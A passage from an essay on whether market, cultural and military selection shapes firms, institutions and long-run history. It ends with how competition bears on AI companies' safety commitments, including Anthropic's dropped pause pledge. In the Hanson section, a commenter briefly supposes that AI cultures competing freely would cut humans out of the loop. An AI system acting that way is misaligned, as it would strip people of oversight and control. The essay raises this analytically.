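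Other evidence suggests that market selection is usually weak. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, found that in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, learning within firms contributed more to productivity growth than shifts between firms. Selection was weak in all four countries, though somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. Secchi (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, identified a possible reason. More productive firms in Italy and France were persistently more profitable, but productivity and profit were at most weakly related to growth. The link from profit to growth is the fifth step in Nelson and Winter's model.

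Shifts in output between firms can even make an industry less productive. *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025) attributes a slowdown in productivity growth entirely to output moving away from the more productive firms, which reduced growth by nearly 1% a year.

Markets remove some unproductive firms, since Foster and colleagues report that low productivity helps to predict which workplaces will close. But the evidence as a whole counts against the idea that industries improve mainly by replacing their firms. It is weaker evidence against Nelson and Winter's theory, because a firm that copies a rival's better routine appears in these figures as a firm that improved by itself, even though the routine has spread by selection. Fear of closure may also push firms to improve, and that improvement would appear in the figures as learning too.

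### Growing alike without growing better

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, also sociologists, asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field become so similar. They proposed three causes, none of which requires the common form to be efficient:

- Governments and funders can force organisations to adopt it. A charity may hire accountants because tax law demands audited books.
- Organisations that are unsure what to do copy those that seem successful. In the late nineteenth century Japan modelled its courts and police on France's and its navy on Britain's.
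- Professionals with the same training bring the same ideas of good practice to every hospital or university that employs them.

Alchian also expected uncertain managers to imitate, but he thought that losses would eventually correct the bad imitations. This correction is weak for organisations such as state schools and public hospitals, which do not depend on profits to survive.

Looking at who adopts a practice, and when, can help distinguish efficiency from conformity. Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker did this for American cities that replaced political patronage with civil service rules. At first, a city's characteristics, such as its size and the share of immigrants in its population, helped predict whether it would adopt the rules. Later, these characteristics were much less predictive, which suggests that cities had begun to adopt the rules because a proper city was expected to have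 them. The rules had high cultural fitness in both periods. DiMaggio and Powell's argument is therefore compatible with selection, but it means we can't safely assume that a common way of organising works well.

### Can a company have descendants?

In *Darwin's Conjecture* (2010), the economists Geoffrey Hodgson and Thorbjørn Knudsen argue that variation, inheritance and selection explain change in any complex population, including firms. They distinguish two kinds of selection. Subset selection removes some members of a population and leaves the rest unchanged, as when half the firms in a town go bankrupt. In successor selection, the survivors also pass on their characteristics to new members, with some variation, as when founders of new firms copy the surviving ones.

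The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) that companies undergo little more than the first kind. He compares them to stars. Long-lived stars are easier to find because shorter-lived ones have burned out, but a star does not pass on its longevity, so stars never develop complicated organs for burning longer. Companies sometimes create spin-offs, but much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who cannot be copied. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can accumulate over only about four generations. By contrast, a gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread, and DNA is stable enough that a second gene, which depends on the first, can spread afterwards.

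Yudkowsky also compares how much information design and selection contribute. Selection supplies one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, each time it halves the candidates. If only one start-up in a thousand survives, selection has supplied about ten bits. Describing how a large company works takes far more than that, so people must have designed most of the organisation.

Readers of the essay replied that companies can copy each other's ideas without any company reproducing, and that a single round of selection can matter even if it creates nothing complex. The first reply is stronger, because Nelson and Winter's theory requires only routines, not companies, to have descendants. A restaurant chain, for example, can open its thousandth branch using much the same manual as its tenth. But copying is often slow and incomplete. One reader pointed out that few American manufacturers adopted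 statistical quality control, a method of monitoring production for faults, despite decades of promotion. Much know-how is also lost when employees leave, though this would not limit firms made of copyable AI workers.

Yudkowsky is probably right that people, rather than bankruptcies, supply most of a company's complexity. But selection still matters, because it affects which of their designs last long enough for others to copy and build on.

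### Why Europe is not a league of cities

There are fewer states than firms, and they last longer, so selection has fewer chances to act on them. The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt examined one important case in *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994). As trade grew in the late Middle Ages, new kinds of government developed alongside the old feudal ties. France became a sovereign state, in which a king claimed final authority within a territory. Northern German towns formed the Hanseatic League, an alliance of trading cities, and much of northern Italy was divided among city-states.

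To explain why sovereign states succeeded, Spruyt emphasised that a king had both the authority and a financial motive to standardise coins, weights and courts across the realm. Each Hanseatic town preferred to keep its own arrangements and let others bear the burden of cooperation. Spruyt thought the common explanation, that sovereign states could raise bigger armies, was insufficient, since the Hanseatic League had won wars against kings and many small states survived.

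Sovereign states also made better partners. A king could sign a treaty and compel his subjects to obey it, but the League could not stop a member town from ignoring an agreement. Outsiders could not always tell which towns belonged to the League, either. Rulers therefore preferred to deal with other sovereign states, so towns and princes joined such states or copied them. The League held its last assembly in 1669. Italian city-states lasted longer, partly because they could make commitments to foreigners much as a king could.

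This account includes competition and copying, so it is a plausible case of selection. But Europe's history is a single case with three main competitors, so luck is hard to rule out. Sovereignty also became more advantageous as more governments adopted it, so the state's eventual dominance does not show that it was always the better form.

### A rule is worth more when others follow it

Spruyt's case illustrates a general difference between rules and tools. *Do institutions evolve like material technologies?* (Molho, Peña and colleagues, 2024) argues that institutions evolve more slowly and less efficiently than tools because the value of following a rule depends on how many other people follow it.

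Suppose some grain traders use an old measure and others use a new one, and they meet at random. A deal is worth 1.0 to each trader if both use the old measure and 1.5 if both use the new one, but it falls through if their measures differ. If x is the share of traders who use the new measure, it pays better only when

1.5x > 1 − x

which means that x has to exceed 40%. Below that, traders who pursue their own profit will abandon the better measure. A better knot has no such threshold, because a fisherman benefits from it even if nobody else ties it.

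This also limits variation, because nobody can try out a new property law alone, as a carpenter can a new saw. People can usually see alternative rules only in other groups. The effects of a rule may take years to appear, and people with different interests will disagree about whether those effects are good. Molho and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in which successive participants adjusted weights on a wheel to make it roll faster. The wheels got steadily faster although the participants' understanding remained poor, because anyone could see which wheel was fastest.

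People can choose well among rules when they can see the results of each equally well. In experiments that let participants move between a group that punished free-riders and a group that did not, most eventually moved to the group with punishment, where they earned more. In real life, moving to a country with better laws is much harder. Good rules can also be imposed by force. After the revolution of 1789, France occupied parts of Germany, abolished the guilds there and introduced equality before the law. Molho and colleagues cite research showing that the regions France occupied for longer remain more innovative today.

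### Rules that people write and rules that nobody planned

Like the fishermen of Alanya, the people of the Swiss village of Törbel made their own rules. Ostrom describes a regulation from 1517 that let each villager send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Villagers could easily check whether others obeyed it, and it tied each family's use of the pasture to the size of its own hay crop. Ostrom found that systems that lasted tended to have clear boundaries, penalties that began small, and ways for the people bound by the rules to change them. She compared these systems with ones that had failed, so her conclusions do not rest on survivors alone.

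The economist Friedrich Hayek emphasised rules that nobody had designed, such as respecting property and keeping promises to strangers. He believed these rules spread because the groups that followed them prospered, even though their members could not have explained why. On this view, inherited rules contain more knowledge than any planner has, so replacing them wholesale is dangerous.

Ostrom and Hayek may each be right about different rules. The villagers of Törbel could see their pasture and count their cows, whereas no one can observe all the effects of property law on millions of strangers. But Hayek's argument does not show that a particular old rule is good, because the rule may have survived by benefiting the people who enforce it.

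English common law, which judges develop case by case, combines design with selection. Each judge writes a deliberate opinion, but nobody plans the whole. Some economists have argued that the common law tends towards efficient rules because wasteful rules lead to more court disputes. Suppose parties challenge 10% of wasteful rules and 2% of efficient ones each year, and judges choose between the wasteful and efficient versions by tossing a coin. Each year 5% of the wasteful rules become efficient and 1% of the efficient ones become wasteful, so the share of efficient rules settles at about 83%, even though no judge prefers efficiency.

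This result depends on which rules people challenge. Critics note that many disputes settle out of court and that judges also care about fairness. Lawyers earn more from rules that generate lawsuits, so they have reason to bring the cases that would produce such rules. The same process could then fill the law with rules that make money for lawyers at everyone else's expense.

### Does social science need Darwin?

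In *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg accepts that Darwinian principles apply to society but doubts that social scientists should change their methods as a result. He grants for the sake of argument that every social practice is an adaptation. A biologist who assumes this about an animal's behaviour can look for a few likely functions, such as finding food or avoiding predators. But a social practice can spread because it is profitable, prestigious, enjoyable or already common, or because an army imposed it. Researchers can seldom run experiments to separate these causes, and they have usually thought of the plausible explanations already. For example, business researchers already look for what makes efficient firms efficient, so telling them to do so doesn't help.

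This is a fair criticism of much evolutionary writing about society, but it undervalues the arithmetic, which helped to explain the spread of small families in Italy. Researchers also have to count openings and closures to find out whether an industry improved by replacing its firms. Bagg might reply that nobody has to use the word "Darwinian" to apply these methods, but researchers do have to think about populations as well as decisions.

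Bagg thinks the approach has lessons for ethics and politics. A practice can spread without benefiting anyone, so its success doesn't justify it. Persuading some people to give up a harmful practice may also achieve little if others gain by continuing. He argues that once hierarchical states and advanced weapons helped societies win wars, some society would eventually have used them to do so, and others would have had to copy it or risk conquest. Ming China may have chosen not to build an overseas empire, but its restraint did not stop European states from building theirs. Bagg concludes that preventing such a practice usually means changing the conditions that reward it. A factory owner who refuses to pollute a river may lose business to one who pollutes it, but a fine larger than the savings from polluting would give the cleaner factory the advantage.

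## Does selection steer long-run history, and is it now too strong or too weak?

A government can fine a polluting factory so that it doesn't outcompete a cleaner one. States have no government above them, so nobody can fine a state for a harmful practice that helps it compete. Some writers on the long-run future therefore fear that competition will lead humanity into ways of life that almost nobody wants. The economist Robin Hanson fears nearly the opposite, because he thinks selection among modern cultures has become too weak to remove norms that will eventually ruin those cultures.

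### Steamships off the coast of Japan

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition explains why societies so often converge on the same technologies. Scholars who reject this kind of explanation often say that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Dafoe answered that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". If one group gains an advantage from a new technology, other groups eventually have to adopt it or lose their resources to the first group.

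Dafoe wanted to explain patterns that nobody planned. Transport has become faster over the centuries, buildings taller and materials more durable, and archaeologists generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig. Ideas and personalities tend to seem most important to scholars who study a single invention closely. They notice, for example, that early designers of the bicycle disagreed about what it should look like.

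Dafoe thinks both views can be right at different scales. A historian who follows one workshop for ten years may never see a war, but over several centuries nearly every society has had to reckon with one. He compares such historians to scientists who study ripples and see only the effects of wind and stones. Those scientists would be wrong to deny that the Moon moves the sea, because it explains the tides. His theory is likewise about ways of life over long periods. One person can decide to make a new kind of art, but spreading it everywhere takes money, so it has to survive economic competition. A whole civilisation also has to withstand its neighbours' armies and avoid exhausting its environment.

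Japan is his main example. By his account, the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. This was fairly safe because Japan was surrounded by sea. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags to wave if they wanted a bombardment to stop, and promised to come back with more ships. After some 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could about Western industry, and within decades Japan was a major military power.

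The case shows that outside force can end a choice that a society has kept up for generations, but not that threats reliably produce modernisation. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Qing China failed to modernise its state when Japan succeeded, and *Geopolitics and Asia's Little Divergence* also asks why outside threats strengthen some states and not others. Dafoe's theory is consistent with China's failure, since it predicts that societies that fail to adapt will lose out, and the Qing dynasty fell in 1912. But this makes the theory better at predicting which practices survive than what any particular government will do.

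Competition can also act through fear alone, as when governments reform because they imagine losing a war. The imagined war works like one of Campbell's vicarious selectors, which stand in for real selection, just as wind tunnels let aircraft engineers test wings without crashing planes. Selection through fear makes the theory harder to test, because a historian could attribute almost any reform to fear of a rival. Dafoe concedes that someone could equally attribute reforms to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness. He also says that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, so the pressure that changed Japan may now be weaker.

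### An economy with nobody in it

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what competition might do once technology can copy and alter minds. He argues that we can't assume evolution will keep producing good things just because it has so far. Even if life had died out early on 999 of every 1,000 planets, people on the remaining planet would look back on an unbroken record of success.

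One of his scenarios goes like this:

1. People learn to scan a human brain and run it as software. These "uploads" can copy themselves.
2. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds.
3. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which puts pressure on minds to standardise.
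4. Uploads start to buy in abilities that they used to have themselves. They begin with arithmetic and end with decisions about their own lives.
5. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking become like people who grow their own vegetables. They are less efficient, and they gradually lose out.

The result could be a rich and intricate economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom objects to this because nobody would be left to benefit from the wealth, not because machines would have replaced biological humans. In a milder outcome he describes, the workers remain conscious but have no time for humour, love, art or sport, because those activities aren't profitable.

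Selection could bring this about quickly. Suppose minds that do their own thinking start at 99% of the population, and their rivals leave 5% more copies in each round. Under the replicator dynamics, the rivals grow from 1% to 99% of the population in about 188 rounds. That is about 4,700 years if a round is a human generation of 25 years, but about six months if a round is a day.

Fast copying would also make competition harsher. Average incomes have risen in modern times because the economy has grown faster than the population, leaving people a surplus to spend on things they enjoy. Human children take many years to grow up, and many couples want only a few. Software has neither limit, and Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days, which would drive incomes down until nobody could afford to do anything but work.

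This argument assumes that rounded, conscious minds are less efficient than the alternatives, but nobody knows whether they are. Bostrom allows that an arithmetic module might work well only with a language module made to fit it, in which case something like a human mind might remain the best design. He doubts that art and play would survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail, because copies don't need to attract mates and auditors could check a mind's qualities directly. Lenders already do something similar when they rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches. He concludes only that we have no good grounds for trusting competition to preserve what we value.

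Bostrom's remedy is to change what competition rewards. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that do their own thinking. In the example above, a tax of just under 5% on the rivals' earnings would cancel their advantage, if copies are made in proportion to earnings. He thinks trying to prevent the unwanted kinds of mind from arising would fail. Even if engineers checked every copy for errors, learning and new combinations of modules would still produce surprises. Some people alive today would also happily give up leisure to make more copies of themselves. A society that banned all experiments might be safe, but he thinks it would be undesirable in itself.

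A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than one that didn't, and selection would resume between countries. Bostrom therefore argues that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or even a self-enforcing shared moral code. He admits that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

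### Did anyone choose farming?

People may have lost control of such decisions to competition long before anyone thought of copying minds. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad. The definition excludes compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

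Assadi's historical example is farming. An area of land could feed more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farmers tended to win when growing populations fought over land. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases, and the writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

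Farming's growth advantage could have been too small for anyone to notice. If farming populations grew only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest, they would go from 1% of humanity to half in about 4,600 years.

Competition between communities explains how farming spread better than it explains how farming began. Assadi presents competition as a plausible reading of the evidence, which includes genetic signs that farmers themselves moved across Europe. The first farmers, however, had no farming neighbours to fear. They may have planted crops to get more food that year, and then had more children than they could feed by hunting. Population growth, rather than a rival community, would then have prevented them from returning to hunting.

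It is also hard to know what people would have chosen. Skeletons can reveal hunger and disease, but not whether parents thought a larger family or a settled home was worth them. Their choice would also have depended on how far ahead they could see. Dafoe says the typical person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. A hunter-gatherer who knew that might have refused to farm, while one who also knew about modern medicine might have accepted for the sake of distant descendants. Farming is therefore good evidence that the way nearly everyone lives can change without anyone deciding that it should, but weaker evidence that nearly everyone would have refused the change.

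### Three ways to stop competition from deciding

Assadi argues that any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** It could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and a world government would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have governed for only a small part of the time that Earth can support life.
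- **Strong multilateral coordination.** States could make and keep agreements with no government above them, as the fishermen of Alanya did. Countries have already cooperated in this way to limit CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.
- **Strong defensive advantage.** Communities that nobody can conquer can ignore their competitors. The people of the Andaman Islands could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them.

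Coordination is difficult even when everyone would gain from it. Suppose two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory accordingly and avoid the losses of fighting. But the stronger country might then use its new territory to demand more, and it can't prove that it won't. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit money they would lose if they broke an agreement, or jointly build robots to enforce it.

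Such machines might not be trustworthy either, and better technology may help deception as much as trust. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for inspecting nuclear warheads. The code had to look legitimate to experts while approving fake warheads, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program could approve an object with very little nuclear material.

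Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the others)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Someone who put the three probabilities at 70%, 60% and 50% would have to give an evolutionary future at least a 21% chance. Assadi doesn't defend particular figures, but he argues that anyone who dismisses the possibility must be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

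The formula gives a true minimum only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. People could avoid one in at least two ways, though Assadi finds it difficult to see how. Competition might produce a world that many people would have chosen anyway, which by his definition would not be an evolutionary future. Competition might also be too weak to decide much, leaving history to habit and chance. If it has only an even chance of producing an unwanted world when none of the conditions holds, the 21% falls to 10.5%. Assadi also says that none of the three conditions would be enough without knowledge, since a world government that can't foresee the results of its policies can't choose the future.

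Modern societies seem able to keep practices that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. He gives two reasons why this may not last. First, income per person can't grow forever on fixed resources, so population growth may one day bring people back to subsistence. Second, technology now changes too fast for selection to spread the institutions best suited to it, but if technology stopped changing, selection could spread them.

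### Hanson's complaint

Hanson thinks selection on culture is already dangerously weak. By cultural drift he means that modern norms change with too little selection to keep them adaptive. The changes may be deliberate and popular, so this is not random drift. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a summary of a talk he gave in 2024, he holds that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures. One family can try a new recipe, but it can't easily try a new system of marriage or a new idea of what makes a life successful. Norms like these are hard to vary within a society, so selection can act on them only between societies.

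He thinks the last few centuries have nearly put an end to such tests. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures gave way to a few hundred national ones, and these are now merging into a single culture shared by the world's elites. Because of peace, health and wealth, cultures now rarely die out as the clans of New Guinea did. Norms are also changing faster than ever. The world economy has been doubling in less than 20 years, which makes old habits outdated, and people admire activists who push for big changes, most of which have nothing to do with helping a society last.

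A hypothetical example shows why this combination could be harmful. Suppose 5% of the societies with a useful norm abandon it each generation, and surviving societies replace those that collapse. If societies without the norm are 20% less likely to survive, the share of societies with the norm settles at 75%. If they are only 2% less likely to survive, societies abandon the norm faster than selection can spread it, and it eventually disappears.

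### Has selection among cultures really stopped?

One reply is that modern culture became dominant by outcompeting other cultures. Millions of people have moved to rich countries, some at the risk of their lives, and many more have adopted those countries' habits at home. On this view, selection caused the loss of variety, and few cultures have ever had higher cultural fitness. This is a good argument against the idea that modern norms spread by accident. But a culture that grows by recruiting outsiders can shrink once few outsiders are left, if its own members have too few children to replace themselves.

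Selection can also act on a culture's norms without the culture dying out. Most slaveholding societies gave up slavery and survived. Hanson's count of a single world culture is also debatable, since people now form online communities with very different values. But most of those communities still live under the same laws and send their children to the same schools, so they can't test a whole way of life as separate peoples once could.

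The harder problem for Hanson is that learning might replace selection. In the example above, suppose that societies without the useful norm are just as likely to survive as those with it, but that in each generation 10% of those without it see the damage and bring the norm back. Even without selection, the share of societies with the norm then settles at two-thirds. Business seems similar, since Dosi and colleagues found that learning within firms contributed more to productivity than shifts between firms.

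A firm's managers can check its accounts every year, though, while the effects of a new family norm on a society may take generations to appear. Molho and colleagues cited such delays as one reason institutions improve more slowly than tools. Hanson's argument is therefore most plausible for norms whose harms appear late. Rapid change alone doesn't support his argument, because norms have to change quickly when circumstances do. His argument also requires that the changes be unrelated to what helps a society last, which is very hard to measure.

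### Fewer children

Falling fertility is Hanson's main evidence. The Jim Rutt Show's *EP 235 Robin Hanson on Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) lists it as a symptom of the wider problem. If current trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews), could eventually replace the culture around them. He has called this projection naive, but still thinks it more likely than any other specific scenario.

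Critics complain that Hanson is unclear about what "adaptive" means. A commenter on his blog post *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* pointed out that he usually mixes up a culture's ability to spread with its effect on its members' reproduction. Having small families, for example, is culturally adaptive because the practice spreads, but genetically maladaptive because those who adopt it have fewer children. Hanson's defenders can answer that a culture needs people to carry it, so one that lowers its members' fertility will stop spreading once it runs out of recruits. That answer is reasonable over several centuries, but it doesn't show that large families are better for the people in them.

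It is also unclear whether weak selection caused the fertility decline. French families were already shrinking by the early nineteenth century, when Europe had many warring states. The other causes Colleran discusses, such as contraception, could reduce fertility even in a world with many cultures and frequent wars.

Fertility might also recover through selection. Bostrom cites evidence that genes influence how many children people have. Culture also influences this. A 1953 study found that women among the Hutterites, a religious group that rejects birth control, had nine children on average. A 2001 study he cites found that university-educated women had 35% lower reproductive success than women with less than seven years of schooling. If technology and society stayed as they are, Bostrom would expect people to evolve a stronger desire for children or an aversion to contraception. He thinks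 a culture that favoured large families might spread sooner than genes with that effect.

Whether such a recovery would come in time depends heavily on how many children stay in a high-fertility group. Suppose 1% of people belong to a group that produces twice its own number each generation, while everyone else's numbers fall by a fifth. If all the group's children stay, it makes up about half of the population after five generations. The total population falls to about 57% of its original size after four generations and then grows again. But if half of the group's children leave and adopt the majority's habits, the group stays the same size. The total population then falls towards 6% of its original size, and the group's share rises towards one-sixth.

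Selection can therefore end a decline in fertility, yet far too late to prevent the losses Hanson fears. But projections over ten generations don't account for new technology, and a culture that noticed the problem could change its policies long before then. Low fertility is a real example of a widespread norm whose followers may have too few descendants to sustain it, but one example doesn't establish that modern norms in general are getting worse.

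### Markets as a substitute for dying out

Hanson writes that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find "new ways to drive adaptation besides mass death and fragmentation". In *The End of Culture*, he suggests using prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, to manage culture. Firms might try this first, since he thinks cultural decay is the main way they now lose value. For whole societies, he suggests governments run for profit, fewer limits on capitalism, or futarchy, his proposal that voters choose a society's goals and use prediction markets to choose the policies.

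Under futarchy, markets might be good at finding policies that raise the birth rate, for example, but voters would first have to make that a goal, and Hanson thinks their values have drifted. He also favors more capitalism, but the reader who objected to his use of "adaptive" also argued that capitalism lowers birth rates, because companies push employees to put work before family and advertise goods that compete with the desire for children. If that is right, freer markets could make the decline worse.

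Hanson became somewhat more optimistic when he considered AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he argues that people resist letting capitalism control more of human life but may let it control much of the world of AIs. If broadly human-level AI or emulated human brains arrive before civilisation declines, competition among them could be strong enough to end cultural drift. He thinks people could prevent this if they love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying AIs to human culture.

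A commenter on the post asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation "would be to cut us out of the loop altogether". Hanson's proposal might preserve a culture's ability to adapt without protecting the people who now belong to it.

### Stopping the process altogether

The philosopher William MacAskill uses the term value lock-in for an event that keeps one set of values in force for an extremely long time. Lock-in would stop values from changing through unwanted competition or cultural drift. Values change today partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. Assadi explains how artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do almost all human work better or more cheaply than people, might remove this cause of change. AI systems need not age, they could check their copies of a set of values for errors,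 and their owners might be able to reset any system whose goals had shifted. In a 2025 essay for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill likewise argued that institutions enforced by AI could give early decisions very long-lasting effects.

Lock-in would protect people from Bostrom's scenarios only if they locked in the right values. A world government that had fixed its values in 1700 might still permit slavery. Lock-in would not necessarily solve Hanson's problem either, because people who prefer small families could use the same technology as people who prefer large ones. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a worldwide totalitarian state would have no freer neighbor to show its people an alternative. Such a state could also let its economy stagnate without falling behind other countries.

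In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for keeping options open through a world with many different societies and plenty of debate, arranged so that morally better ideas tend to win over time. He recognises that this would require some lasting rules, such as protections for free speech. Cultural selection would continue, but it is meant to favour ideas supported by good reasons over those backed by armies or profits. The proposal would fail if persuasive ideas often beat better ones, but a few fixed rules still seem safer than a complete set of fixed values, because people could keep correcting their mistakes.

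### What would tell the two worries apart?

Bostrom and Hanson could both be right, because selection can be strong for some practices and weak for others. A state may lose a war within years of giving up modern weapons, but not suffer for a century after giving up large families. The two conflict most clearly over remedies. A world government might protect valued ways of life from competition, but it would remove the rivals that could show where it had gone wrong. Assadi notes Hanson's concern that such a government would decay without competitors. Hanson hopes instead for free competition among AIs and emulated minds, which is very nearly the situation in which Bostrom's mindless economy develops.

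Part of this disagreement is about values. Bostrom asks whether conscious and enjoyable lives will continue, while Hanson asks whether a culture can adapt well enough to last. A civilisation of tireless, joyless workers could adapt well enough to last without containing any of the enjoyable lives Bostrom asks about. Historical evidence can't settle which of these concerns matters more.

But evidence could show how strong selection is. Researchers could list practices that should harm a country's wealth or influence, such as heavy restrictions on nuclear power, and record which countries have them before looking at what happens next. If those countries lost wealth or influence and then dropped the practices, or if other countries stopped copying them, competition would still be constraining states. If the practices lasted for generations without these effects, Hanson's view would be more plausible.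 Researchers would have to track the practices that disappeared as well as those that survived, and check whether a country changed course because of competition or because its citizens changed their minds.

Fertility offers a more direct test of Hanson's view. If countries with few children raise their birth rates by changing policies or norms, learning can correct at least one serious problem without cultures having to die. If only insulated religious groups keep growing, selection is correcting the problem that learning failed to correct. To tell which is happening, researchers would need new measurements of how many children leave those groups and how closely people's family sizes resemble their parents', because the studies that Bostrom cites are decades old.

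## Do competition and persuasive ideas decide how AI is built?

Birth rates may take generations to show how strong selection on norms is. AI companies provide a quicker test because they change their rules within a few years and often publish their reasons. If restraint puts companies at a competitive disadvantage, as Dafoe and Assadi would expect, costly safety commitments should become rarer, because companies that keep them will lose money and staff to rivals, and others will drop them to avoid those losses.

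A theory of cultural and institutional evolution is useful here only if it predicts which commitments will last across the industry, regardless of who is in charge. It isn't needed to explain why executives think about rivals whenever they plan.

### OpenAI and its investors

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a for-profit arm that capped what investors could earn. Fortune (2024) reported that the cap and the unusual structure may have deterred some investors, although the company had recently raised $6.6 billion, the largest venture capital round in history. In December 2024 OpenAI said it needed still more capital, citing the hundreds of billions of dollars that major companies were investing in AI. It wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness".

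OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital and gave Microsoft a 27% stake. The nonprofit kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's chair (Taylor 2025, *Built to benefit everyone*). Critics quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* argued that the nonprofit had given up far more than it received. If the old cap had limited investors to $1 trillion in total and the company made $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $9 trillion, whereas a 26% stake would bring it only $2.6 trillion.

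Competition for capital explains well why OpenAI dropped the cap. Investors selected against it by preferring companies with conventional shares. But OpenAI changed its structure because of what it expected to need, not because it was failing under the old one. It also imitated other companies to some extent. In *Why OpenAI’s Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission*, the company noted that many others already used its new legal form, the public benefit corporation, which has to weigh a public purpose against shareholders' interests.

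Law explains what survived OpenAI's restructuring better than competition or persuasive ideas do. OpenAI negotiated with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before the deal closed, and Taylor writes that the company made several changes as a result. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that scrutinised the restructuring, reports that the nonprofit can still halt the release of a model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

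Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of AI capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

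That is nearly a textbook description of selection against restraint. But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to a loss it feared, much as some governments have reformed because they feared losing a war. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, instead emphasises that the old policy was badly designed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says this was the main reason he had pushed for the change for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next thresholds within two years. Protecting those models from state-backed thieves by then would have meant pausing, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would have been so damaging that he felt enormous pressure to conclude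 it hadn't.

He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone else into acting. Anthropic (2026) says that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that there is little risk of them helping someone make weapons. Even a large laboratory trial has not shown that the risk is high.

Karnofsky's explanation depends on competition more than he suggests. If no rival could get ahead in the meantime, a safeguard that takes years to build would cause only a delay. Competition therefore helps explain why the flaw mattered, and his year of advocacy helps explain the timing of the policy change.

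The promise may never have been very firm. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that earlier versions of the policy had an escape clause in case rivals lacked similar protections, and they already thought the company unlikely to pause. They also note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. But according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders believe the company broke its word, and some now consider such promises from any AI company worthless.

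Anthropic replaced the old promise with some that depend on its competitors. It will delay development if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that its models are safe. It will also delay if all its competitors at the frontier can make such a case and it can't match them. The second condition is hard to meet. If each of five competitors had an independent 80% chance of making such a case, all five would succeed only 33% of the time. With ten competitors, that would fall to 11%.

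In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if they could trust one another to hold back. Karnofsky denies that AI companies are in this position, because he thinks some companies not far behind a rival would see its pause as an opportunity. If he is right, more trust between companies would not be enough to produce a pause, and governments would have to impose one.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

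Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, accepted a limit on its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026 by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data before release. The company publishes its models' weights, the files that let anyone run and alter a model, and can't recall them once people have downloaded them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

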